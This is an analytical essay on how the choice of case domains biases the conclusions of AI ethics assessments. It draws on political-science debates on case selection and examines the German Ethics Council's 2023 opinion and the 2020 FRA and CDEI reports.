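# How the choice of case domains steers the conclusions of AI ethics assessments

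## What a case domain is and how it can shape a conclusion

Assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) are reports, audits, laws and company frameworks that judge which of the technology's risks and ethical problems matter. Governments, ethics councils, researchers and companies have produced many of them. People now use AI in so many settings that hardly any assessment covers them all. Instead, assessments examine a few in detail, such as medicine, schools, public administration or the companies that build the most capable models, and draw general conclusions from what they find. The German Ethics Council, for example, examined four fields.

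The choice of case domains can change a report's conclusions. A report about hospitals and schools may rank the problems of AI quite differently from one about armies and banks, even if both get every fact right. Political scientists call this kind of effect selection bias and have argued about it for decades, mostly in studies of wars, revolutions and economic growth. Legal scholars have a related worry about judges who base general rules on single disputes. Neither literature is about AI, so its lessons apply only by analogy, and in places the analogy is loose.

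### The parts of an assessment

Suppose a couple ask an inspector how dangerous a house is before they buy it. The inspector's report is an assessment. The inspector examines the kitchen and the bathroom closely, so those rooms are the report's case domains. In an AI assessment, case domains are areas of use or activity, such as medicine or policing, that serve as examples. The inspector chose those two rooms because most of the accidents that came to mind had happened in rooms like them. That reason is the selection rule, whether or not the inspector writes it down. The report leaves out the garage because the couple asked only about the living quarters. The garage is therefore a scope exclusion, which is something that the mandate or the authors rule out in advance.

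The inspector's finished report has two pages on scalds and wet floors and one line on the wiring. Scalds therefore have high salience (prominence in the findings and recommendations), and wiring has low salience. In the last paragraph, the inspector concludes that the danger in a house comes from heat and water. This is the generalising step, from the rooms examined to the whole house or to houses in general. That conclusion may be wrong even if every observation in the report is accurate.

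### Five ways a selection shapes a conclusion

Assessors tend to choose domains where harm has already come to light. This is reasonable, since a known harm comes with documents, victims and experts. But it is selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases because they already show the result that the study is supposed to explain or measure. Cases chosen this way can reveal a lot about how a harm comes about, but not how common it is, because they leave out the places where nothing went wrong.

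A different problem arises when all the chosen domains share a feature. In medicine, education and public administration, for example, a trained person with some authority makes decisions about an individual who depends on the result. An assessor who studies only these three may conclude that the typical danger of AI is a professional who relies too heavily on a machine's recommendation. That conclusion doesn't cover a criminal who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner, because no professional or client is involved. The assessor can't tell from the chosen domains that others lack the shared feature, because all three have it.

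Each domain also has its own ethical vocabulary. Doctors work with informed consent, the agreement of a patient who understands the treatment, and officials work with due process, the right to a fair procedure with reasons and an appeal. If software flags people as high-risk, someone assessing it in a hospital will probably ask whether the patients agreed to its use, while someone assessing it in a benefits office will ask how claimants can contest the flag. The first will recommend better consent forms and the second a better appeals process, although the software is the same. Neither vocabulary is much help in considering people who never deal with an AI system themselves, such as the targets of a cyberattack that someone planned with its help.

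Sometimes the domains are well chosen but the conclusion is worded too broadly. A study of three domains can support the statement "in these three domains, bias was the main problem", but it can't support "bias is the main problem of AI" without further argument that the other domains are similar. This is the easiest of the five problems to fix, since only the wording has to change, which may be why it is easy to leave uncorrected.

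Finally, some harms appear only when somebody looks at several domains together. An assessment that examines each domain separately will miss these cross-domain harms, however many domains it includes. For example, if hospitals, banks and employers all rent the same model, reviewers who each study one sector may find a tolerable error rate, but none of them will find that the same people get turned away in every sector.

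### An invented example with numbers

The scores below are invented. They show how serious three problems are in each of six domains, on a scale from 0 to 10. The problems are bias against groups of people, loss of human skills, and deliberate misuse.

| Domain (invented scores) | Bias | Loss of skills | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| Education | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Administration | 9 | 4 | 1 |
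| Military | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Finance | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| AI companies | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| *Average of medicine, education, administration* | 6.7 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| *Average of military, finance, AI companies* | 3.7 | 2.3 | 8.0 |
| *Average of all six* | 5.2 | 4.3 | 4.7 |

An assessor who studies medicine, education and administration will rank bias first, loss of skills close behind, and misuse too low to merit much discussion. A colleague who studies the military, finance and AI companies will rank misuse first by a wide margin and loss of skills last. Both use the same set of scores, so their rankings differ only because they chose different domains. When all six domains are included, bias ranks first and misuse ranks above loss of skills.

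There are twenty ways to choose three domains out of six. Bias ranks first in eleven of them, misuse in seven, and loss of skills in two (medicine and education, together with either the military or the AI companies). So an assessor with a strong prior view could find a reasonable-looking set of domains to support any of the three answers. The choice of domains could also lead to one of these answers by accident, even if the assessor had no prior view.

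The six-domain average also depends on which domains were selected, so it isn't the true result from which the other averages deviate. It weights each domain equally, and weighting them by the number of people affected might well produce yet another order. The overall figure of 4.7 for misuse fairly describes only one domain in the table, finance.

### Geddes and the missing cases

Geddes (1990), *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, is a widely taught demonstration from comparative politics, the study of how countries differ, that case selection can change a study's answer. Geddes re-examined three well-regarded arguments that, in her view, rested on cases chosen for their outcomes. Political scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, which is the outcome a study tries to explain. She reasoned that explaining why countries A and B grew quickly requires finding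 something that they have and slower-growing countries lack. A study of A and B alone can show what the two have in common, but not whether the slower-growing countries have it too.

Geddes first tested the claim that repressing labour helps poor countries grow. Scholars had based it mostly on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, all of which had grown fast while their governments kept unions weak. Using human rights reports from the US State Department, Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions, legal and fairly frequent strikes) to 4 (banned or wholly controlled unions, or severe violence against workers). She then compared the scores with World Bank figures for growth per head between 1960 and 1982. She left out communist states, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars.

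Geddes found that repression accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth among seven East Asian countries. In the full sample of developing countries, the figure fell to 7 per cent and the slope was slightly negative. Some of the theories applied only to countries that had already industrialised to some degree, so Geddes also tested the subset at least as advanced as South Korea, where the figure was 1 per cent. Regional specialists had picked East Asia because they knew the region, not because of its growth. But East Asian countries grew by 5.2 per cent a year on average, against 2.2 in Latin America and 1.0 in Africa, so choosing the region meant selecting for high growth. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a comparison of two variables leaves out everything else that affects growth.

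The second argument was Theda Skocpol's in *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a study of France, Russia and China. Skocpol argued that a foreign military threat pushes state officials into reforms, a powerful upper class resists them, the old regime splits, and peasants in self-governing villages use the opening to revolt. She had checked some of these steps against countries without revolutions, such as Prussia and Japan, but not the step that starts with foreign threat. Geddes took nine Latin American countries that in her judgement had the right upper class and the right villages. She counted only a lost war with invasion or loss of territory as a threat, and allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow. Seven defeats led to no revolution, and two revolutions, in Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, came without a defeat. Only Bolivia, which lost a war in 1935 and had its revolution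 in 1952, fitted the theory.

The third study was selective in the years it covered. The economist Albert Hirschman had suggested that inflation in Chile might subside on its own as competing groups learned that nobody gained from it. His data ended in 1961, after two years of 5 and 10 per cent inflation, down from 84 per cent in 1955 and 33 per cent in 1959. Geddes extended the series to 1972 and found no sign of such learning. The two years of lower inflation seemed to result from one conservative president's stabilisation programme.

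### What Collier and Mahoney changed

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, accepted the warning but disputed most of the demonstrations. Their central idea is the frame of comparison, the set of cases against which it makes sense to test a claim. A study of high growth needs slow-growing countries in its frame, because without them "high" has no meaning. But a wider frame is not always better. If causes work differently in the added cases, which they call causal heterogeneity, a changed answer may reflect that difference rather than bias in the original sample.

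Their complaint about the Latin American test is that Geddes applied Skocpol's theory to former colonies without first arguing that its limits were wrong. Skocpol had restricted the theory to wealthy, ambitious agrarian states that had never been colonies, and had explicitly set aside Mexico and Bolivia. Sekhon, in *Quality Meets Quantity* (2004), also objects that Geddes's figures count against Skocpol only if a foreign threat must always produce revolution. If a threat merely raises the chance, the same data support the theory. One defeat in eight was followed by a revolution, a high rate compared with two revolutions in all the undefeated years of nine countries. Sekhon still thinks Geddes was right about Skocpol's research design, which did not supply the data for such a comparison.

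Collier and Mahoney noticed that Geddes's result on labour repression ran in the wrong direction. Cutting a sample down to its high scorers normally makes a real cause look weaker. In their illustration, the outcome rises by 0.77 for each unit of the cause across the full range, but by only 0.18 among cases that score 120 or more on a scale of 200. Geddes had instead found a stronger link in the fast-growing group. Collier and Mahoney suspected that her choice and coding of countries explained part of the contrast, since the more advanced sample seemed to leave out Thailand, Indonesia and the Philippines. They also found that Geddes, in quoting Hirschman, had skipped a sentence in which he allowed for the opposite reading of Chile.

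The point about direction has less force against the five-country studies. In the published version of the paper, Geddes distinguishes two errors. A statistician with a narrow sample may miss a relationship that exists. A writer of case studies is more likely to notice a trait that all the cases share and assume, without checking, that the unexamined cases lack it. AI assessments consist largely of prose about a few domains, so the second error is the one that threatens them. Collier and Mahoney describe a similar error, in which researchers who study extreme cases are good at discovering new and intricate explanations but then overestimate how widely those explanations apply. They also warn that studying the same cases more closely, though valuable in other ways, does not remove the bias.

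This weakens all three of Geddes's demonstrations but not the principle behind them, and Collier and Mahoney themselves call wider comparison indispensable. The domains an AI assessment needs to cover therefore depend on what it claims. A report on welfare offices doesn't need a chapter on the military if its conclusions are about welfare offices, but if they are about AI in general, leaving out domains unlike the welfare office is a defect. Causal heterogeneity, however, is a reason not to simply add more domains. Skills may fade among doctors for one reason and among soldiers for another, and a single score for "loss of skills" across both would then mean little.

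### Schauer and the vivid case

More cases may not be enough. Under the common law, judges make general rules while deciding particular disputes. Its defenders hold that a real dispute, with real people in it, shows a judge what a rule will do in practice. In *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer thought it could just as well mislead, because the judge tends to take the dispute at hand as typical of all the disputes the rule will later govern.

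He drew on psychology to explain how this happens. People judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic), so a hurricane last week raises their estimate of how many will occur in the next ten years. They also use the first case they consider as the starting point for estimating the rest, an effect called anchoring, which persists even when experimenters warn them about it. And they look for the striking features of that case in others. A judge must also decide the case, and will want a rule that gives the right result for the parties.

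One of his examples is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama official used a libel suit against the civil rights movement and its supporters in the press. The US Supreme Court responded with a rule that protects the press very strongly in all cases about public officials, and no other country adopted it in the next forty years. Another example is *Kumho Tire* (1999), which was about what counts as expert evidence. The expert in that case blamed the manufacturer for the failure of a tyre that its owner had repaired badly and driven on while it was bald. The court made a rule suited to dealing with bogus experts, though it had no serious data on how many experts were bogus.

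Schauer admitted that these cases might also be unrepresentative, and said they proved that the distortion exists. But he also took them to support the view that it is frequent, and a handful of cases chosen because they show the distortion cannot establish that. He conceded that legislatures suffer from it too, as when a single murder leads to a statute named after the victim. *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply, finds his description of the risks persuasive but suggests that his verdict on the common law as a whole "may be too severe".

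People who write AI assessments seldom have to rule on anybody's case, so they avoid one of these pressures, but the others apply to them as much as to judges. Schauer adds to Geddes the point that the order and vividness of cases matter as well as their number. If an assessment begins with one notorious scandal and then covers ten more domains, its writers may well look for the features of the scandal in all ten and end with recommendations that would have prevented that scandal.

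### The rival explanation

In many assessments, the mandate or the authors' ethical framework may have determined both the domains and the conclusions, rather than the domains shaping the conclusions as described so far. If the couple ask the inspector about dangers to a toddler, their request determines both where the inspector looks (the stove and the stairs) and what the report covers (burns and falls), so inspecting two more rooms would change little.

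If the framework counts only wrongs that an institution does to the people in its care, misuse by outsiders does not count as an ethical problem, and the misuse column drops out of the invented scores. Bias then ranks first for the trio of medicine, education and administration, and also for the trio of the military, finance and AI companies. It ranks first in sixteen of the twenty possible trios, up from eleven. A critic would be wrong to blame the choice of domains for the missing chapter on misuse, because the framework had already excluded misuse.

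Critics complained that Alexander George and Richard Smoke's well-known political science study of military deterrence contained almost nothing but failures of deterrence. George and Smoke had asked how failures differ from one another, and Collier and Mahoney accept that this question justified the selection. They add that in a few places George and Smoke used the same failures to judge deterrence theory as a whole, which the selection could not support. So a mandate can explain why a study uses certain cases without justifying generalisations from them.

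Telling the two explanations apart takes evidence beyond the list of domains. If the main conclusion already appears in the mandate, or in a chapter of principles that the authors settled before considering any domain, the domains probably illustrate the conclusion and did not produce it. If two bodies with similar mandates and frameworks examined different domains and reached different rankings, the choice of domains is the more likely cause. The top-ranked harm may also really be the largest, in which case almost any reasonable choice of domains would have revealed it.

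## The German Ethics Council's four fields

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) advises Germany's parliament and government on ethical questions, chiefly in medicine and the life sciences. Its 24 members in 2023 included doctors, lawyers, philosophers and theologians. On 20 March of that year, the Council published a long opinion on AI in German, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023). *Humans and Machines* (2023) summarises it in English. The Council examined four case domains, which it called fields: medicine, school education, public communication and public administration. From these it drew ten overarching topics, each with a recommendation.

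The Council set out its philosophical assumptions before discussing the four fields, and it explained why it chose them. Readers can therefore check which conclusions depend on the fields and which follow from the assumptions alone.

### What the Council settled before the fields

In October 2020 Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the Bundestag (the German parliament), asked the Council for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethics of the relationship between humans and machines. The Bundestag had set up two study commissions, one on AI and one on vocational training for a digital workplace, and Schäuble wanted the Council to add a more fundamental treatment. The philosophical slant therefore came from his request. The Council's account of the request mentions no particular fields, so the Council seems to have chosen them itself.

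The Council turned the request into one guiding question, whether handing tasks to machines expands or diminishes human authorship. Authorship here means people's experience of being the originators of what they do, which the Council treats as a basis for autonomy. For each use of AI, it asked whose options for action grow, whose shrink, and how far the machine replaces a person. The answers can differ for people affected by the same system. For example, software that scores benefit claimants may help the official who uses it and harm the claimant.

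The German Ethics Council also decided, before discussing any field, who can be responsible for what a machine does. It argued that an action in the strict sense is purposeful, intentional and controlled, and that machines don't act because they have no intentions. Only a being that can act can bear moral responsibility, so responsibility stays with the people behind the machine in their various roles. Holding the machine responsible would mean treating it as a person, which the Council considers inappropriate now and for the foreseeable future.

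The premise about intentions is the weak point, because functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they consist of, could accept that a machine has intentions. The Council replied with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following precise instructions. It also argued that human reason depends on having a body, a culture and a life among other people. According to a footnote in the German text, most members thought no technical progress could remove the difference between humans and machines, while a minority would say so only of the present and the near future.

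An assessor who holds that machines cannot act will probably look more for careless delegation than for systems that work against the people in charge of them. The Council demands effective human control, mainly so that people don't delegate too much to machines. This emphasis came from its philosophy, and choosing different fields would not necessarily have changed it.

The order of chapters does not prove that the Council reasoned in that order, since authors often write their principles last, but other evidence suggests that it did. Landgraf (2023), in *We insist that people continue to have the last word*, quotes Armin Grunwald, a member of the working group that drafted the opinion, as saying that the Council had put a clearly formulated image of humanity at the beginning. In the German text, the Council describes the four fields as examples that make the earlier considerations concrete,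 which fits illustrations better than a sample from which conclusions are drawn.

### Two reasons for four fields

The German Ethics Council gave two criteria for selecting its fields. According to paragraph 18 of the summary, it considered fields in which AI has already brought especially broad changes or may soon do so. According to paragraph 122, it deliberately chose sectors that differ greatly in how far AI has penetrated them and in how much human activity AI may replace. Social media were at one end of this range, and German schools, where the use of AI was probably still the exception, were at the other. The Council adds in the same paragraph that all four fields have "highly asymmetrical relationships and power dynamics".

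The rule about broad changes excludes very few fields. In 2023, banking, recruitment and warfare were also fields that AI might soon change. The rule about variety applies to the whole set, so any four sufficiently different fields would satisfy it. The Council's choice meets both rules, but many other sets of fields would too.

The rule about variety has merit as research design. The Council varied the amount of AI, a possible cause of the problems, rather than selecting on the outcome by choosing only fields where AI had already done harm. It could therefore compare heavy use with light use. It concluded, for instance, that the strong presence of digital technology in public communication had made individuals and society dependent on it, which nobody could have said of digital technology in German schools.

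The Council's earlier work may partly explain its choice of fields. It had published opinions on health data in 2017 and on care robots in 2020. In *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* (2023), its chair, Alena Buyx, told reporters that the new opinion built on both. The Council already knew medicine, and with several doctors among its members, it would have needed a reason to leave the field out. The two earlier opinions explain the choice of the other three fields less well.

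The Council also had some of the fields in mind early. At a hearing in February 2021, an opening speaker named medicine and education among the areas of society that AI affects (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2021). *Humans and Machines*, the German Ethics Council's undated web page about the working group, lists the selected fields as "medicine, communication, education and democracy", without mentioning public administration. So the list changed at some point, unless the Council was using "democracy" loosely to cover the work of public authorities. The members may have first chosen fields they thought important and later worked out what the fields had in common. Committees often work like this, and it would explain why the published rules are consistent with the selection but don't determine it.

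### Risks and recommendations in the four fields

The German Ethics Council made 39 recommendations for the four fields, nine to eleven for each. In medicine it expected real benefits, such as earlier detection of tumours and less routine work for staff. Its main worries were that doctors would lose skills they no longer practised, and that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's result more readily than a person's, would lead them to neglect their duty of care. The Council recommended that decision-support software present its results in a way that makes this danger visible and prompts the doctor to check them. It also called for training to counter the loss of skills, and it ruled out completely replacing doctors, even where they are scarce. But it recommended that all relevant groups of patients have access to an AI application if careful studies show that it works better than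 conventional treatment.

Psychotherapy was a special case because software had sometimes replaced the therapist in practice. The Council thought therapy apps might reach people who would otherwise get help too late or not at all, but it was concerned about weak safeguards for quality and privacy, and about users becoming emotionally attached to an app.

In schools, the Council saw opportunities for personalised learning and for pupils with special needs. But a school that collects data on how its pupils learn could also use the data to track or stigmatise them. Pupils might become isolated, or less able to solve complex tasks, and teachers might lose skills. The Council therefore wanted stricter evaluation for tools that take over more of a teacher's work, and it opposed replacing teachers entirely. It also thought the available technology did not justify analysing pupils' attention and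 emotions from video or audio recordings. Some members would accept such monitoring in future if it demonstrably improved learning without intruding too far on privacy or autonomy, while others wanted to ban attention monitoring in schools.

The chapter on public communication is mostly about social media. Most platforms earn money from advertising, so their algorithms select content that keeps people online. As a result, sensational and emotional posts, including false news and hate speech, spread faster. When platforms try to remove harmful posts, legal incentives may lead them to delete lawful ones too. The Council admitted that nobody knew how large these effects were and that some of the data were contradictory, but it considered the processes too important to democracy to be ignored. It recommended external checks on how platforms select and delete content, and better access to platform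 data for researchers. It also recommended considering a public European alternative to the commercial services.

In public administration, officials use software to estimate job-seekers' chances, allocate benefits, assess risks to children and predict crime. The Council feared that officials would accept the results without checking them and that biased data would lead to discrimination. It also worried that people seeking help might lose the personal conversation in which they and a professional work out what they need. One of its examples was AMAS, an Austrian system that predicts whether a person will find work again. Critics had objected that its use put a restrictive budget policy before the needs of the unemployed.

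The Council suggested examining whether to reverse the usual duty to give reasons, so that an official would have to justify following the machine's recommendation and not only departing from it. It also said that people affected by a decision should be able to inspect the grounds for it and object. The Council gave no general verdict on predictive policing. It asked for a broad public debate and for better crime prevention to be weighed carefully against the risks of discrimination and intrusions on privacy.

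The Council's treatment of automation bias shows how much the field can influence the remedy. The Council found the same problem among doctors and officials, but it proposed better displays and more training for doctors, while suggesting that officials might be required to justify agreeing with the machine. A hospital could require the same of its doctors. The remedies probably differ because giving reasons is already a central duty in administration, as training is in medicine.

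### Where the ten topics come from

The German Ethics Council says that its analysis of the four fields found ten topics relevant to all of them, though sometimes in different forms. If this test is applied strictly, a problem confined to one field, such as the coarsening of political debate online, cannot become an overarching topic, however serious it is. Adding a fifth field could remove topics from the list but not add any.

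The table lists the fields that most clearly support each topic, along with any support from outside the fields. Some of the assignments are judgement calls, since most topics are at least faintly connected to every field.

| Overarching topic | Clearest support in the fields | Support from outside the fields |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding or diminishing options for action | All four | The guiding question |
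| Knowledge and predictions from AI | All four | The argument that only people bear responsibility |
| Sorting individuals into statistical groups | Administration, medicine | The statistical methods behind AI |
| Loss of human skills | Medicine, education | General remarks on delegating tasks |
| Privacy, autonomy and surveillance | Education, communication, administration | Little |
| Use of data for the common good | Medicine | The 2017 opinion on health data |
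| Critical infrastructure and dependency | Communication | The example of electricity grids |
| Path dependency, secondary use and misuse | Communication, but weakly | The many possible uses of machine learning |
| Bias and discrimination | Administration, medicine | Existing AI ethics guidelines |
| Transparency, control and responsibility | Administration, communication, medicine | Existing guidelines and the argument about responsibility |

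The topic of options for action restates the question that guided the Council from the start, so it would have come up in any field.

For AI-generated knowledge and predictions, the Deutscher Ethikrat identified what is unacceptable in each field. In medicine, it is unacceptable for a clinic to leave diagnosis and treatment entirely to digital systems and bypass the patient's informed consent. In education, it is unacceptable to replace teachers completely. In public communication, the problem arises when people can no longer tell who is responsible for an opinion or a factual claim, or when digital measures block the exchange of arguments. In administration, it arises when citizens don't realise that a machine has taken over a decision, or when the takeover prevents effective checks. Although the examples come from the fields, the philosophical chapters supply the underlying rule that a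 person who can take responsibility must remain identifiable.

Public administration best supports the Council's warning about sorting people into groups. At the press conference with Buyx, Judith Simon, who chaired the working group, imagined software that predicts with 99 per cent certainty that someone will commit a crime. The person in front of the official could still be the one in a hundred who won't. The same difficulty arises wherever people use statistics to judge individuals, such as when a doctor applies a statistical prognosis to a single patient. The Council would have found it just as easily by studying recruitment or lending.

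The German Ethics Council's concern about the loss of skills depends more heavily on its choice of fields. Doctors and teachers train for years and then exercise judgement that software might take over. The Council extended the concern to whole societies, which might become too vulnerable to technical failures if they delegate too much. Its proposed remedies, such as special training programmes, still resemble those for hospitals and schools. The topic might have come up elsewhere too, but it would probably have been less prominent in a study of fields such as fraud and insurance.

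Privacy has support in every field, but one of its key terms, "chilling effect", changes meaning. In the part of the summary on public communication, it means that people keep quiet because they fear abuse or the deletion of their posts. In the overarching topic, it means that people change their behaviour because they fear being watched or analysed. The second meaning fits classroom monitoring and predictive policing better than it fits the passages where the term first appears.

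The Council would almost certainly have included bias and transparency whatever fields it chose. It notes that both appear in nearly all the AI ethics guidelines it mentions, and it cites a 2019 overview that had already counted 84 sets of guidelines. The concern with using data for the common good goes back to the 2017 opinion, where the Council developed the idea of data sovereignty, which is meant to combine individuals' control over their data with socially useful research. The idea returns in the recommendations on medicine, education and online marketing.

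Critical infrastructure and misuse are harder to derive from the four fields. The German Ethics Council introduces infrastructure with the example of electricity grids, which belong to none of them. Public communication is the field most closely linked to infrastructure, since the Council regards the large platforms as infrastructure on which most online behaviour depends. It then warns that hospitals, schools and authorities could come to rely on too few suppliers.

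In its summary, the Council bases its argument about misuse on the many uses of machine learning, which make it hard to tell use from misuse. It could also have drawn on its own examples of disinformation and automated fake accounts, but it does not. It asks developers to plan for dual use, where a technology can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes, and for effects beyond a single sector. The Council therefore recognises that harms can cross domains, but the summary contains no worked example.

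These two topics suggest that the Council could notice issues outside its four fields. They also show that the list did not come only from the field studies, although the Council's own account suggests it did. If the members could add power grids because they knew the grids mattered, they could have added other topics for the same reason.

### The argument about unequal power

In its recommendation on privacy, the German Ethics Council asks for special attention to vulnerable groups because many uses of AI involve unequal power. In the four fields it examined, a doctor knows more than a patient, a teacher grades a pupil, a platform decides what its users see, and an authority can refuse a citizen money. A critic could say that the Council chose fields with unequal power and then reported unequal power as a general feature of AI. The reasoning would be circular if the Council had chosen the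 fields for that feature.

The Council's wording only partly supports the critic. The Council says it deliberately chose fields with different levels of AI use. It mentions unequal power separately, as something all four fields have in common, and does not call it a reason for the choice. The German text is also more cautious than the English summary. It says that all four sectors include uses of AI with unequal relationships and power, some of them considerably so, while the English summary describes the sectors themselves as highly asymmetrical.

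Four fields that all involve unequal power cannot show how common unequal power is elsewhere, whatever the Council's reason for choosing them. The critic would have a strong case if the Council had claimed that unequal power is typical of AI, or that it makes the harms of AI worse than they would be between equals. To support the second claim, the Council would have needed at least one field where the parties are roughly equal.

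The Council claimed less than that. Unequal power is not one of its ten topics, and in its recommendation on privacy the Council refers to "many" contexts, a claim that four fields this large support considerably. Its other point, that people must take more care to protect the weaker side where power is unequal, is a moral claim that no sample of fields could confirm or refute.

The Council had also raised the issue in its general chapters, before it turned to the four fields. It argued there that anyone who transfers a task to a machine should consider whose authorship grows and whose shrinks, and that this involves questions of justice and power. An assessor who starts from that argument will look for the weaker party in any field, and would soon find one in recruitment or lending. Choosing different fields would therefore not always change the result.

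The charge of circularity is therefore mostly wrong, but a narrower criticism is justified. In all four fields, the main relationship is between an institution or a professional and an individual who depends on them. The Council therefore addresses most of its recommendations to hospitals, schools, platforms and authorities, and offers little to someone harmed by a stranger using AI. The chapter on communication partly makes up for this by covering disinformation campaigns and fake accounts, but there too the Council mainly asks platforms and lawmakers to act.

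### A broader rule at the launch

The German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat) was careful about generalising in its opinion. It wrote that the overarching topics would probably also matter in fields it had not covered. It described its central insight as the need to decide about delegation case by case, considering the context and the people involved.

The German Ethics Council's (2023) press release was less careful than the opinion. It quoted Buyx as saying "AI must not be used to replace people" and calling this one of the baseline rules for the ethical evaluation of AI. The rule in the opinion is narrower and forbids the complete replacement of people wherever a personal encounter is necessary to achieve the purpose of the activity. Buyx told reporters that the rule only sounds simple and that one has to look closely at each area, but people are likely to remember the short version.

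The choice of fields may have made the short version sound more plausible than it is. Personal encounters are central to medicine, teaching and social work, and so to much of what the Council examined, but not to content moderation, which it also discussed. The people who check posts for the platforms often work in precarious conditions and regularly see executions, child abuse and suicides. The Council saw an advantage in algorithms that can filter out such material without anyone having to look at it, but warned that they often misjudge the cultural and social context. Even so, there is a strong ethical argument for replacing people in this case, which comes from the Council's own four fields.

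### What has no chapter

The Deutscher Ethikrat's table of contents lists no chapter or section on employment, finance, the military, companion chatbots or general-purpose AI. The Council mentions all of these in passing except companion chatbots. Employment comes up in its discussion of software for job-seekers, and it uses hiring software as an example of a system that influences decisions without making them. It cites finance as an area where algorithms learn to forecast from past data, and its history of AI includes the military among the institutions that promoted research. Its closest example to a companion chatbot is a therapy app to which a user becomes attached.

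Timing partly explains the opinion's limited treatment of general-purpose AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, less than four months before the opinion appeared and about two years after Schäuble's request. The Council mentioned it in the introduction and the technical chapter. At the press conference with Buyx, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, a vice-chair of the Council, said that ChatGPT forces people to consider what education is for and which knowledge and skills pupils need. But the Council described most AI applications as performing assigned tasks within narrowly defined limits. Choosing four areas of use made sense for such technology, but it makes less sense for a single model that doctors, pupils, officials and advertisers all use.

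The Deutscher Ethikrat (2017) held a forum on autonomous weapons at its annual meeting on autonomous systems, and the forum's moderator, Steffen Augsberg, was still a member of the Council in 2023, so timing does not explain the absence of the military. The guiding question does not explain it either. A weapon that selects its own targets is one of the clearest cases of handing a human decision to a machine, so the question justified a chapter on the military more than one on schools.

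A division of labour with the Bundestag's study commission on AI does not explain the gaps either. The Council left out work and external security, which the commission had already dealt with, but it took up health, education and public administration even though the commission had dealt with those too.

The missing fields may have affected the conclusions about jobs most. None of the ten overarching topics is about employment or income. The German Ethics Council opposed completely replacing doctors because patients would suffer, and teachers because education requires a personal relationship. It hardly considered what would happen to the doctors and teachers themselves. Job loss could have passed the Council's own test for an overarching topic, since AI could take over work in all four fields. The members looked at hospitals and schools mainly with patients and pupils in mind, and a chapter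 on employment would have made the staff harder to overlook.

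## Health and policing in two European reports of 2020

The German Ethics Council studied its four fields within one philosophical framework, so its opinion can't show what an assessor with other aims would have found in the same fields. Two reports from 2020 come closer to showing this, because both cover health and policing but were written under different mandates and with different methods. A risk that appears in both reports probably comes from the domain, while a risk that appears in only one more likely reflects that report's mandate or method. Neither inference is safe on its own, because both teams drew on existing research, which could make them agree for reasons unrelated to the domain, and they sometimes studied different uses of AI within the same domain.

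### Interviews with users, and panels of experts

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) published *Getting the Future Right* (2020) to inform the AI legislation that the European Commission was preparing. The report covers four main case domains: social benefits, predictive policing (forecasting where crimes will happen, or who will commit or suffer them), health services and targeted advertising. Two are mainly public uses of AI and two are mainly commercial. FRA chose them because they are particularly sensitive for fundamental rights. This comes close to selecting on the outcome, so the cases can't show how often AI interferes with rights, and FRA did not try to estimate that.

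A contractor carried out the fieldwork in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain, which differed in their use of AI and their policies on it. The fieldwork included 91 interviews with officials and company staff who worked with AI, and ten with experts such as lawyers, supervisors and members of non-governmental organisations. Many interviewees came from outside the four areas, for example from banking, tax and migration. The agency did not interview patients, benefit claimants or suspects.

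The interviewers began with an open question about risks. People in private companies most often named inaccuracy, and officials most often named bias. The interviewers then asked about fundamental rights in general, and finally about specific ones, mostly data protection, non-discrimination and ways to complain. FRA later presented these three subjects as the themes that applied to most uses of AI. Asking about them directly made them more likely to come up, though they may well be the most important. The agency noted that interviewees rarely raised discrimination before being asked about it.

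The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised the British government, and its terms of reference included looking for opportunities as well as risks. CDEI's *AI Barometer* (2020) covers five UK sectors: criminal justice, financial services, health and social care, digital and social media, and energy and utilities. CDEI chose sectors that differed in their use of personal data, their digital maturity, their mix of public and private services, and their regulation. Like the German Ethics Council's rule about variety, this way of choosing sectors doesn't require anyone to suspect a harm in advance.

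More than 100 experts took part, from government, regulators, industry, universities and civil society. For each sector, the Centre first listed risks for the next three years, drawing on policy and academic literature. Panel members then saw two risks at a time and chose the one that seemed more likely or more harmful. A list of 26 risks contains 325 possible pairs, and enough of these choices produce a ranking without anyone scoring a risk. If two risks seemed equally likely, perhaps because both were already happening, members chose the one whose effects would come sooner.

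CDEI plotted the survey results on a chart of likelihood against impact and used them to start workshop discussions. The criminal justice survey had 22 respondents and covered 26 risks, and the health survey had 21 respondents and covered 30 risks.

### Health

Most of the health tools that FRA's interviewees described help doctors interpret images. One hospital used software to read brain scans after strokes, and a company had developed a program that estimates the probability of breast cancer from mammograms. An interviewee who discussed the stroke tool worried that good early results would tempt doctors to examine the images less carefully. Another said that if the breast cancer program contributes to a wrong diagnosis, the radiologist is liable and nobody has legal recourse against the developer. Some interviewees added that patients often don't know that a doctor is using AI.

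CDEI's health panel rated ten of its 30 risks as both likely and high in impact. Algorithmic bias was the only risk on all three top-five lists: likelihood, impact, and the two combined. The ten also included poor medical advice from apps and websites, cyberattacks, a loss of trust in health institutions, and two ways AI could widen health inequalities.

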